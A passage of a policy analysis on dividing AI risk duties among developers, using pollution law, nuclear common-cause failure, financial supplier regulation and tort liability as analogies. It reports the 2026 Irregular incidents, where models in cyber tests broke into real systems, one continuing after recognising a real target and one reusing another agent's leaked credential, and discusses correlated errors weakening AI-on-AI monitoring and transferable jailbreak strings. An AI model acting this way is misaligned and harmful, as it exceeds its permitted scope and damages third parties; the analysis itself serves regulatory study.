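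The EPA had set its cost level at what it called the "knee in the curve", the point beyond which more spending would achieve very little. Some of the remaining states and companies asked whether that point would be the same for a much smaller group. The EPA's plan included a clause that kept it in force if members left, but the Supreme Court majority in *Ohio et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency et al.* (2024) found that the EPA had not answered the question by including this clause. The Court voted five to four to suspend enforcement against the challengers while their case continued.

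The majority found only that the EPA had probably failed to explain why the same duties still made sense for a smaller group of states. It didn't decide that a smaller group must have different duties. Justice Barrett argued in dissent that the number of states appeared to make no difference, because the EPA had based its limits on nationwide data about what each type of plant could achieve at a reasonable cost.

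In the example, suppose A moves beyond the regulator's reach but its model stays available. B and C's duties then depend on why the regulator chose a threshold of 4.6 units. If it considered this a reasonable amount for any developer to spend, then B and C should keep their original duties, as Barrett's argument suggests. Their cuts would cost 3.9 units and leave the combined risk at about 1.23%. But if the regulator chose the threshold to bring the combined risk down to 1.0%, it now needs a higher one. B would have to cut 0.27 points and C 0.13, at a combined cost of 21.3 units, more than five times what they would have paid with A's help.

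B and C would have good reason to complain. The states in *Ohio* argued that compliance would put them at a competitive disadvantage to states that had escaped the plan, and B and C would also have to make up for a risk that A had created. But the public would face the excess risk whether or not the regulator could reach A. American courts have disagreed about this in the pollution cases. Farber observes that the appeals court treated each upwind state as responsible for its own contribution, although one can also read the law as allowing any set of cuts that solves the downwind problem.

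The answer would be different if A shut down and withdrew its model. B and C would then have a combined risk of only 0.8%, so the regulator would have no reason to require them to cut it. By contrast, the states that left the EPA's plan were still polluting. A regulator should therefore explain in advance how duties will change both when a firm escapes the rule and when its risk disappears.

The EPA has since begun to dismantle its plan. AP's *EPA plan would begin rolling back ‘good neighbor’ rule on downwind pollution* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency proposed to approve eight states' own ozone plans, and that its head, Lee Zeldin, called the previous approach a "one-size-fits-all, federal mandate". A lawyer for the Sierra Club, an environmental group, replied that the change would excuse states whose pollution harms their neighbours. A regulator that requires different cuts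 from different states can evidently still be accused of treating them all the same if the cuts all come from one threshold.

### Setting aside part of the total

The US Clean Water Act offers another way to divide a joint limit. When a river or lake is too polluted, the state or the EPA calculates its total maximum daily load, the most of a pollutant it can receive and still meet the quality standard. It then divides this total:

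Total load = wasteload allocations + load allocations + margin of safety

Wasteload allocations are for sources with an identifiable outlet, such as factories and sewage works, and become limits in their permits. Load allocations cover diffuse sources such as farm runoff, together with natural background pollution. The margin of safety allows for uncertainty about how discharges affect the water. The authority can also reserve part of the total for future growth.

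A regulator could divide the 1.0% limit similarly. Suppose it held back 0.1 points as a margin of safety and another 0.1 for new developers, leaving 0.8 points for A, B and C. They would then have to cut 0.6 points instead of 0.4. Even with the cheapest division, the total cost would rise from 9.1 to 14.3 units with the margin alone, and to 20.6 with both.

The margin might still be far too small. If the estimates for A, B and C could be three times too low, the regulator would have to bring their estimated total down to about 0.33% to be confident of staying within the limit. A margin that large could be so expensive that the regulator would do better to improve the estimates first.

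Open-weight models already in circulation resemble farm runoff, because the regulator can't directly reduce their risk through a developer's licence. It would have to subtract that risk from the total before dividing the rest. The EPA also expects "reasonable assurance" that diffuse sources will cut their pollution before a factory gets a looser permit based on those cuts. An AI regulator could take the same precaution by giving B and C light duties only if it can make A deliver most of the cut.

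### The case for identical duties

If attackers can switch freely to the model with the weakest safeguards, the combined risk equals the highest individual risk. The ceiling of 0.35% then gives the best result in the table, while the least-cost cuts leave B at 0.39%. C's improvements under the least-cost division would not lower the combined risk, because attackers would use B's model. Cuts by A and B alone would give the same 0.39% for 7.2 units instead of 9.1.

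Identical duties are also easier to administer. To enforce a ceiling, the regulator must estimate each firm's risk but not its costs, and a developer can tell what it must do without confidential information about its rivals. The regulator also has fewer exceptions to negotiate, so large firms have fewer opportunities to lobby for favourable ones.

Proportional cuts reward weak safeguards, which a ceiling does not do. After proportional cuts, A may still carry a risk of 0.43% and C only 0.21%, so the firm that started with the highest risk keeps the largest allowance. If A expected such a rule, it could let its risk rise to 0.8% before the regulator measured it. Its share of the 1.0% limit would then be 0.50 points instead of 0.43, leaving less for B and C. The regulator could prevent this by using figures from before it announced the rule, but the industry changes so quickly that those figures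 would soon be out of date.

C starts below the 0.35% ceiling, so it could relax its safeguards until it reached that level, and the combined risk would rise to about 1.05%. To be safe even if every firm used its full allowance, the ceiling would have to be about 0.33%, which would cost A and B 12.7 units. The regulator could instead forbid firms below the ceiling from increasing their risk, but C would then have a stricter duty than A because it had been more careful.

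Duties to provide information should be identical even if duties to reduce risk are not, because the regulator can't combine figures that the firms measured in different ways.

### The case for differentiated duties

The main advantage of differentiated duties is their lower cost. Replacing identical cuts with the least-cost division saves the group 3.3 units and leaves the public no less safe, provided the risks are additive. A cheaper rule may also be easier to tighten over time.

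The second argument concerns the firms' ability to pay. If one unit of cost is $10 million, identical cuts would take about 0.1% of A's yearly revenue of $20 billion, 3.6% of C's $2 billion and 12% of B's $300 million. The least-cost division would still take almost 9% of B's revenue, compared with 0.3% of A's. Many safety costs are also fixed. An evaluation programme that costs $5 million a year is trivial for A, but it would take nearly 2% of B's revenue and might stop a newer company from entering the market. Established developers would then face less competition, which gives them a reason to support expensive duties for all developers.

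However, B's risk is 0.5% whatever its revenue. If the regulator excused B for being small, A and C would have to cut their risk further, or the risk to the public would remain above the limit. A better response is to separate who does the work from who pays for it, for instance by giving small developers free access to testing tools.

Trading can achieve the same separation. Suppose the regulator starts with proportional duties but lets firms pay one another to make extra cuts. At a price of 4.6 units per tenth of a point, B and C would each pay A about 1.3 units to take over part of their cut. The firms would end up with the least-cost division, and all three would save money:

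| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net cost without trading | 2.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| Net cost with trading | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 9.1 |

Trading would be dangerous if attackers could switch between models. C could pay A to improve its safeguards while leaving its own weak, and attackers would then move to C. Pollution trading has a similar problem, because it matters where the pollution falls. Farber explains that in 2008 the appeals court rejected an EPA trading scheme that addressed the region's combined emissions without ensuring that each upwind state reduced its own significant contribution to pollution in neighbouring states.

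A regulator that divides duties by cost also depends on the costs that firms report. If A falsely claimed that its improvements cost as much as B's, the regulator would ask A to cut only 0.16 points, which would halve A's real cost from 5.2 to 2.6 units. The total cost would rise to 10.2 units, slightly more than under proportional cuts, so the false claim would remove the whole advantage of dividing duties by cost.

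Even an honest firm may be worse off for becoming more efficient. If B invented a safeguard that halved its costs, the least-cost rule would give it a larger share of the work, and its bill would rise from 2.6 to 3.2 units. B might prefer not to invent the safeguard, or to keep it secret. Fixed duties with trading avoid this problem because B could sell its extra cuts, lowering its net cost from 3.9 to 1.9 units. This is a strong reason to set duties in a simple way and let firms trade where switching isn't a concern.

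### A common minimum with heavier upper tiers

Identical and differentiated obligations can be combined. Suppose each developer's risk is capped at 0.4%, which forces A to cut 0.2 percentage points and B 0.1, at a total cost of 6 units. The combined risk falls to 1.1%, and the regulator can then divide the remaining 0.1-point cut among the three firms by cost. The total cost is 9.1 units, the same as without the cap, because the cheapest division already leaves every firm below 0.4%. A stricter cap would cost more but would give better protection if attackers could switch between developers.

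The total cost depends on how the last 0.1 points are divided. If the upper tier contained only A, the cost would be 11.0 units, more than under a uniform ceiling of 0.35%. If it contained A and B, the cost would be 10.7 units. A regulator that defined the tier by revenue would also leave out B, despite its 0.5% risk, and include C.

The EPA's 2011 rule used tiers based on the size of the remaining problem. For sulphur dioxide, the EPA set a threshold of $500 per ton for one group of states. According to Farber, it raised the threshold to $2,300 for another group because it found that $500 wouldn't bring the air downwind of those states within the limits. An AI regulator could similarly start with a common set of safeguards, estimate the combined risk that would remain, and impose heavier duties only on developers whose further cuts would help remove the excess.

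This combination can still fail if there are many small developers. Suppose eight new firms each have a risk of 0.1%. All of them meet the minimum and fall below the upper tier, but together they add about 0.8 percentage points. A, B and C would have to reduce their combined risk from 1.4% to 0.2% to keep the total at 1.0%. With 11 such firms, the total would exceed 1.0% even if A, B and C shut down.

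Differentiated obligations can also fail if the minimum standard is too weak for models that attackers can easily substitute for one another. Suppose the minimum allows a risk of 0.4%, and developer A's heavier duties bring its risk down to 0.3%, at 5 units more than the minimum requires. Attackers then use developer B's model, where the risk is still 0.4%, so the public gains nothing from A's extra spending.

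## Dependencies that several developers share

A regulator that gives A, B and C separate duties assumes that each firm controls its own risk, which isn't true if they have a shared dependency. This is a supplier, tool, dataset or service whose failure would affect several developers at once. The outside tool that A, B and C use to detect misuse is an invented example. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI found a real one, the company that all four had used to test how well their models could carry out cyberattacks.

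### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards for one reason, so that their failures are not independent. In the 1970s the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to estimate the effect in nuclear plants, known as the beta-factor model. It divides a safeguard's failure probability Q into two parts. A fraction β (beta) of the failures strike every safeguard at once, and the rest are independent. For two safeguards:

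P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

P(at least one fails) = 2Q − P(both fail)

The table shows the results if each safeguard fails with a probability of 1%.

| β | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 1.98% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.89% |
| 1 (always together) | 1.00% | 1.00% |

With a β of 0.1, the two safeguards fail together about 11 times as often as they would if they were independent, while the chance that at least one fails drops slightly.

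The chance that both fail matters when one system backs up another. For example, an attacker may have to get past C's own filters and then an outside monitor, and a hospital that can switch from A's model to B's loses its service only if both stop working. The chance that at least one fails matters when a single failure is enough to cause the harm, as when one developer loses control of a model or attackers can move to whichever model has lost its protection. If each failure adds the same amount of harm, β doesn't change the expected total, because the expected number of failures stays at 0.02. But simultaneous failures may do more damage than separate ones if they overwhelm responders.

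A common cause of failure also makes extra safeguards less useful. If the safeguards are independent, adding a third cuts the chance that all of them fail from 0.01% to 0.0001%. With a β of 0.1, the chance falls only from 0.11% to 0.10%, so a regulator that required a third safeguard would make developers spend money on a very small reduction in risk.

Suppose the tool that A, B and C share has a 0.1% yearly chance of a failure that would lead to a catastrophe at all three firms, and that each firm's figure already includes this 0.1%. The combined risk is then about 1.20%. The formula for independent risks gives 1.39% because it counts the shared failure three times. But the chance of a catastrophe at all three firms in the same year rises from about one in 11 million to about one in 1,000.

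If the toolmaker fixed the fault, each of the three firms could truthfully report that its own risk had fallen by 0.1 percentage points. The combined risk would also fall by only 0.1 points, to about 1.10%. A regulator that credited each firm with the full reduction would count the same repair three times, for a total of 0.3 points.

Engineers estimate β from long records of equipment failures or from checklists, and often get values between 1% and 10%. No such record exists for AI safeguards. The model is also crude for groups of three or more safeguards, because it assumes that a failure affects either one of them or all of them. Later versions allow for causes that affect only some.

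### The Irregular incidents

Irregular, a security company, simulates cyberattacks to find out what a model can do before its developer releases it. In some tests, models were told they had no internet access, but the test environment was mistakenly connected. The name of one fictional target also matched a real web domain, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In a small fraction of runs, models broke into real systems, mostly because they took those systems to be part of the exercise.

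| Developer | When | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April onwards | Four incidents. In one, a model reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model's malicious software ran on 15 outside systems. |
| Google | May 2026 | A model entered protected systems at three companies, then stopped |
| Meta | Early July 2026 | A model gained access to information and changed a website's database |
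| OpenAI | Irregular notified it on 29 July 2026 | A model broke into one real website |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular's environment as the setting for the first three incidents, which Anthropic found among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic explained in a follow-up that it identified the January incident later because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Meta's case involved an unreleased version of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

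Google's case became public only in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google told the three companies but said it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. An Irregular spokesperson said the same problem had affected the other developers.

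The companies' accounts differ on how far the fault extended. Irregular traces all the public disclosures to one test scenario. Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and that the common factor was the open internet connection. Withdrawing one scenario solves the problem if Irregular is right, but if the fault lay in the environment itself, every test that ran there is suspect. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that Irregular's account did not include the total number of incidents.

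No company has accepted sole responsibility. Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the matching name. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and cited time pressure. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular, admitted that better checks on either side could have prevented the incidents, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which leaves open who was at fault. OpenAI (2026) attributed its case to a misconfigured environment and announced a review of how it works with outside testers.

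Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to check fictional names against real domains before every run. It also promised a white paper on safe testing, which still had no publication date in early November.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It resumed the tests after asking every organization that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt the same practices. Under these practices, testers verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and monitor runs in real time so that they can stop one that goes too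 far.

These incidents show that one supplier's mistake can affect four rivals, however careful each is with its own systems. They provide much less evidence about the size of β, because the failures happened months apart and no one has published how many tests shared the fault. The damage was also far less than the catastrophes that risk thresholds cover would cause.

In the same summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside the simulated networks in a test by a second shared tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given them internet access. OpenAI reports that two of the 19 events involved its model. In one of them, the model reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view, so a lapse by one developer's model helped another's go further than it should have.

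### Clouds, chips and contractors

The infrastructure behind AI is concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips and the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that dependence on a few cloud and model providers creates a single point of failure for the industries that use them.

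On 18 November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people at the same time. A business that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT would have lost access to both. However, an outage mostly harms people who depend on a model and doesn't make the model more dangerous. A chip shortage might even slow the growth of risk by delaying new models.

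Security flaws in shared infrastructure are more relevant to a risk threshold. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in widely used Nvidia software that separates different customers' AI workloads on the same machine. Nvidia issued a fix. If a thief had found the flaw first, several developers could have lost secrets at once through no fault of their own.

Developers also share the contractors who supply human-written examples and ratings for training. Scale AI worked for Google, Meta and OpenAI until Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. Google and OpenAI then moved to end or reduce their work with it because neither wanted a rival to see its plans. A shared contractor could also weaken several companies' models in the same way if it gave the same poor guidance to everyone who rates answers about dangerous chemistry, and none of those companies would see the pattern in its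 own data.

A dependency can also be several steps removed from the developer. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes how a chain of breaches at outside suppliers let unauthorized people use Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model. One link was LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many developers' models. Attackers allegedly breached it because of fake security credentials from Delve, one of LiteLLM's suppliers. A regulator that asked developers to list only their direct suppliers would not have learned about Delve.

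Outside evaluators are also becoming a shared dependency. In November 2026, OpenAI chose four organizations, including METR, to examine its models and safeguards from the inside, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR also assesses Anthropic, so if METR's methods miss a kind of danger, both companies may be falsely reassured. But an evaluator that works with several developers can give a regulator comparable figures. The regulator could get those figures and reduce the risk of shared errors by having a common evaluator run the same tests on every developer and assigning each developer a different second evaluator that uses its own methods.

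### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers can share a weakness without sharing a supplier, because their models learn from similar data in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

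Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. But Kim and colleagues also found that the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. This is worrying for frontier AI, where the models are the largest and most accurate. The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are mistaken. It is not a β, because it doesn't measure how often both are mistaken.

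*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and models that graded other models' answers gave higher scores to those similar to themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, published later in 2025, Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests, which have no single right answer, and found that models from different companies often gave strikingly similar responses.

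These findings matter for safeguards because developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks. Together they would miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 5% if the second monitor also missed half of the attacks that the first one missed. B might therefore buy a second monitor from C to satisfy a rule requiring two layers of defence and get much less protection than the rule is meant to provide.

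Attackers can exploit weaknesses that several developers' models share. In 2023, Zou and colleagues developed strings of text that defeated the safeguards of freely available models, then tried them on commercial ones (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). The strings worked in about 88% of attempts on GPT-3.5 but only 2% on Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, but the gap shows that different developers' models can differ widely in how vulnerable they are to the same attack, so a regulator should measure how much specific models' weaknesses overlap instead of assuming one value for the whole industry.

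The Irregular incidents are newer but less controlled evidence. Models from four developers received the same false information about internet access, and each developer's models attacked a real system in some runs. The models behaved differently from one another once there were signs that the targets were real. Google's model stopped in all three cases. One Anthropic model carried on after recognizing that it had reached a real company, while the newest Anthropic model stopped. The shared environment caused the initial mistake, so the incidents are weak evidence that the models would have made it independently.

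Reed and colleagues worry about correlated behaviour among AI agents acting for competing firms. Agents built on similar models might adopt the same trading strategy without agreement between their owners, and move a market faster than human herding does. Competition law deters people from coordinating, but it has little effect on agents that arrive at the same strategy independently.

### When one firm's safety depends on another's

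A shared dependency also changes what each firm gains from protecting itself. *Interdependent Security* (2003), by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, uses airlines to model when a firm would pay for protection that covers only part of its risk. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still reach its aircraft in a bag transferred from a careless airline.

Suppose two AI developers each have a 0.1 probability of suffering a serious security failure through their own carelessness. A safeguard that costs 90 removes this risk. A developer without the safeguard also has a 0.2 probability of causing a failure at the other developer, for instance through a tester they share. A failure costs the affected developer 1,000, and each developer can suffer this loss only once. The table gives each developer's expected cost.

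| | B invests | B doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | A 90, B 90 | A 290, B 100 |
| **A doesn't invest** | A 100, B 290 | A 280, B 280 |

If B invests, A faces only its own risk, an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Removing that risk costs 90, so A invests too. If B doesn't invest, A pays 90 for the safeguard and still expects to lose 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 because of B, a total of 290. Without the safeguard, A expects to lose 100 from its own risk and 0.9 × 200 = 180 because of B, since B can cause the loss only in the 90% of cases where A's own carelessness hasn't already caused it. That totals 280, so A saves 10 by not investing.

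Both outcomes are therefore stable. Neither firm would stop investing while the other invests, or start while the other does not, even though each would be 190 better off if both invested than if neither did. Developers could be stuck in the worse outcome even if they all understood the problem and cared only about their own losses.

A regulator can get all the firms to invest without requiring each of them to do so. If the law requires B to invest, A will choose to invest too. Alternatively, a fine of slightly more than 10 for not investing would persuade both firms to invest, even though the safeguard costs 90. Neither firm would want to abandon the safeguard afterwards, so the regulator would rarely have to collect the fine.

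Which firm a regulator requires to adopt a safeguard can matter more than how many firms it requires to do so. Suppose developers A, B and C have the same direct risk, but A has many more links to the others. Without a safeguard, A has a 0.3 probability of causing a failure at each of the other firms, while B and C each have a 0.1 probability. The safeguard costs A 95 and the others 85 each. It is worth 100 to a firm if both of the others have it, and less if they don't, because a failure at an unprotected firm could still cause the loss.

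| Firm the regulator binds | Value of the safeguard to the others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 81, B 63, C 63 | Nobody invests |
| C only | A 90, B 70 | A and B still don't invest |
| A only | B 90, C 90 | B and C both invest |

A regulator that began with the cheapest improvements, as under the cost-based rules for air pollution, would start with B or C. Binding only one of them would not change what the other developers do. Binding A costs more, but it leads B and C to adopt the safeguard too. A also gains, because the safeguard it pays 95 for is then worth 100 to it.

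The model depends on several assumptions that may not hold for AI. It assumes that a firm can suffer the loss only once. If a firm could suffer it twice, an unprotected A would expect to lose 300 when B didn't invest, so A would pay for the safeguard whatever B did. Requiring a few firms to invest also leads the others to invest only within a limited range of costs. In the two-firm example, each firm invests without any rule if the safeguard costs less than 80, and neither invests if it costs more than 100, even if the other is protected. The model also assumes that the firm itself bears the full loss of 1,000. If it bore only 800, the safeguard would be worth at most 80 to it, and requiring B to invest would not lead A to do so. Liability law determines how much of the damage a developer has to pay for.

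A firm also gains less from the safeguard as the number of unprotected firms grows. If each unprotected firm has a 0.2 probability of harming each of the others, ten unprotected rivals reduce the safeguard's value to a firm from 100 to about 11. Kunreuther and Heal found that in some situations the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of firms grows.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI developers, but firms in other industries have acted on the same reasoning. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, because a second accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. A catastrophe caused by one AI developer could likewise harm the others through public anger or an emergency ban.

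### Duties on the supplier

The most direct response to a shared dependency is to regulate the company that everyone depends on. Financial regulators have started to do this because many banks use the same few technology suppliers.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for financial firms since January 2025, lets European authorities designate technology suppliers as critical. The authorities consider how badly a supplier's failure would affect the financial system, how many important firms rely on it, and how easily those firms could replace it. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An overseer can inspect a critical supplier, demand information and recommend changes. It can fine a supplier for refusing to cooperate with an investigation, but not for rejecting a recommendation.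 As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend or end their use of the supplier.

The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with disruptions, and take part in exercises. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of 2026, and all the main model developers to become candidates once British financial firms rely heavily on their models.

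Reed and colleagues identify several weaknesses. Many suppliers are foreign, and their governments may object. Each country that designates a supplier adds its own rules, which may contradict the others. Above all, the regulator must combine information from suppliers and their customers to spot a system-wide danger, and it may lack the expertise. Reed and colleagues suggest that the law might require the AI providers to do this analysis, which would give them considerable influence over the result. Microsoft funded the research, and its cloud business is on the DORA list, so it has an interest in arguments against overlapping rules.

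An AI safety regulator could adapt the British test by designating any supplier whose failure could push developers' combined risk over the limit. In the example, A, B and C would have to spend at least 2.3 units to lower the combined risk from 1.2% to 1.0% on their own. If the toolmaker fixed its fault first, they would spend 0.6 units to remove the remaining 0.1 percentage points. The repair is therefore worth up to 1.7 units to the group, but a regulator with no power over the toolmaker could not order it.

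This approach assigns part of the risk to the company that can reduce it most cheaply, instead of dividing that part among the developers. The developers keep their own duties. Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible for complying with the law when it hires a supplier. An AI developer should likewise have to check its testers, which Anthropic concedes it could have done more thoroughly.

The British test has the same weakness as the individual cut-offs in AI laws. It considers all of one supplier's services together but doesn't add up the risks from different suppliers.

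A regulator can also reach suppliers indirectly through contracts. British financial firms that outsource important work must ensure that the supplier discloses serious problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that this led suppliers to offer standard terms for financial customers. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the 2026 incidents, argues that a buyer should be able to find out months later whether its own tests ran on a faulty setup. Anthropic's missed incident supports this, because it shows that a developer can have the affected transcripts and still overlook them. But if every developer negotiated separately, a small company like B would probably get weaker terms than A. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing the same terms for all.

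### Limits on sharing

In US nuclear law, General Design Criterion 5 prohibits operators from having reactors share equipment that is important to safety unless they can show that sharing won't significantly impair the equipment's function. In particular, an accident at one reactor must not prevent an orderly shutdown of the others.

The criterion doesn't ban sharing altogether because a shared connection can contain an accident as well as spread one. Both happened in the Fukushima disaster in 2011. Hydrogen from the damaged third reactor flowed through connected ventilation ducts into the fourth reactor's building and exploded there, although the fourth reactor had no fuel in it. Elsewhere on the site, one surviving diesel generator at the sixth reactor also supplied the fifth, and operators shut down both safely.

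Applied to AI, the criterion would require developers to show that the failure of a shared monitor or tester would not disable their safeguards at the same time. Developer A could do this by keeping a second monitor based on a different kind of model, or by having its own staff verify that a test environment is sealed. Anthropic's new practices come close to this for outside testing, but they focus on making each test safer and still allow developers to use the same tester.

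Requiring developers to use separate safety tools can reduce safety if those tools are worse than a shared one. Suppose a shared monitor fails in 1% of years, while three separate monitors would each fail independently in 3%. Using separate monitors cuts the chance that all three developers lose protection at once from 1% to about 0.003%, but raises the chance that at least one does from 1% to 8.7%. If attackers can move freely to an unprotected model, the shared monitor is much safer.

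The criterion gives every operator the same duty, but it would burden some AI developers more than others. A can afford to build its own monitor, whereas B might have to spend a noticeable part of its revenue on one. It's also unclear who should justify the sharing. A single company usually runs all the reactors at an American nuclear site, so it can plan them together, but three rival developers may choose the same tester without knowing it. If only the last developer to sign up had to prove that sharing was safe, it would bear the whole burden even if A and B had created most of the dependency. A fairer rule would require all current users to make the case jointly or split the cost of a backup.

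### Information exchange between neighbouring sites

European law on chemical plants deals with firms that endanger one another without sharing equipment. The Seveso III Directive covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. An accident at one site can set off or worsen an accident at another, which the directive calls a domino effect. Article 9 requires authorities to identify sites, or groups of sites, where this is more likely because of their location and what they store.

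Operators in such a group must exchange enough information for each to take account of the overall hazard in its safety policy, management system and emergency plans. They must also cooperate in informing the public and any neighbouring sites that fall outside the directive. The directive is one of the few laws that treat independent companies as a group because of the danger they pose together. The authority doesn't have to prove that the companies have a common policy, which competition law would require, or that any of them has broken a rule.

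For AI, the regulator would have to define neighbours by their suppliers, how similar their models are or how easily attackers can move from one developer to another. It could ask every developer for a confidential list of its testers, cloud providers and monitoring tools, then tell developers when they share a dependency. No developer would need to see another's full list.

The way the Irregular fault came to light supports such a duty. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an incident with a different cause. Anthropic began to search its own records on 23 July, found its first three incidents the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. The fault had gone unnoticed since at least January, but the developers it affected learned of it within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, because OpenAI had published an embarrassing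 failure and Anthropic had acted on it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, as Google later did about its own case, the open connection might have remained in use for longer.

Developers should have more freedom under competition law to exchange facts about a supplier's fault than to agree on a joint delay. They would still have to protect details that could help an attacker. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share evidence, such as records of what a model did, so that they don't have to negotiate during an incident.

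Article 9 covers sites in both of the directive's tiers, which depend on the quantity of dangerous substances at a site, so a smaller plant must share information with a larger one. All operators in the group have the same kind of duty to inform, but what each must then do depends on its own site. An AI regulator could similarly require C to report its suppliers even if C's size exempted it from heavier duties.

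The directive also has a rule for substances that jointly exceed a threshold within a single site. Each substance has its own threshold, but an operator with several substances of a similar kind must express each quantity as a fraction of its threshold and add the fractions. If it holds 60% of one threshold and 50% of another, the total is 110% and the site is covered, although neither substance exceeds its own threshold. The rule does not add quantities across sites, so two neighbouring companies, one at 60% and the other at 50%, may both remain outside the directive. Even where Article 9 covers a group of companies, the directive requires them to take account of the overall hazard but sets no limit on it. If A, B and C told one another everything and their combined risk was still 1.20%, a rule modelled on Article 9 would not determine which of them had to reduce it.

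## Liability and insurance shared among developers

A regulator can divide duties among A, B and C before anything goes wrong. If a catastrophe happens anyway, a court has to decide which of them must compensate the victims, and developers that expect to pay have a reason to be more careful. Tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm, has several rules for harm that more than one firm may have caused. No court appears to have applied these rules to a group of frontier developers, so their application to A, B and C below is by analogy.

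Suppose attackers use AI to cause $1.4 billion of damage, and all three developers were negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable care. Dividing the loss in proportion to their yearly risks of 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.3% would assign $600 million to A, $500 million to B and $300 million to C. Suppose also that A goes bankrupt before paying anything.

### Harm that several firms caused together

In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952), a Texas landowner claimed that salt water from two companies' pipelines had killed the fish in his lake. The companies had acted independently, and nobody could separate the damage each had done. The Texas Supreme Court held that he could recover his whole loss from either company, a rule called joint and several liability. A company that pays more than its share can then require the others to reimburse it through a claim for contribution.

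A right to contribution is worth only as much as the other companies can pay. In *Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood* (1987), a woman was hurt on a Disney ride when her fiancé rammed her car. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney. The Florida Supreme Court upheld an order for Disney to pay 86% of her damages, everything except her own share.

If the attackers used all three models, the victims could claim the full $1.4 billion from B or C. A court might then divide A's unpaid share between B and C in proportion to their own, with B paying $875 million and C paying $525 million. But B's yearly revenue is $300 million. If B failed too, C would owe the full amount, although it contributed only 21% of the summed risk. The rule therefore gives C a strong reason to care about its rivals' safety and finances.

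Many American states have since limited the rule because they consider it unfair to defendants like Disney. Florida abolished it for most cases in 2006. Since 1986, California has held defendants jointly liable only for economic losses such as medical bills, and each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

### Harm from an unknown source

A victim may also be unable to prove whose model the attackers used. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired towards a third, and birdshot hit him in the eye. The two were equally likely to have fired the shot. The California Supreme Court held both liable for the full loss unless one of them could prove that the shot wasn't his. This rule is called alternative liability.

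Under this rule, A, B and C would each have to prove that the attackers had not used its model. B might prove this with complete usage records, but C could be liable for the whole loss if its records were poor. Courts usually apply the rule to small groups and expect the victim to sue every possible wrongdoer, so the claim could be weaker if A's bankruptcy kept it out of the case.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't identify which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made those pills.

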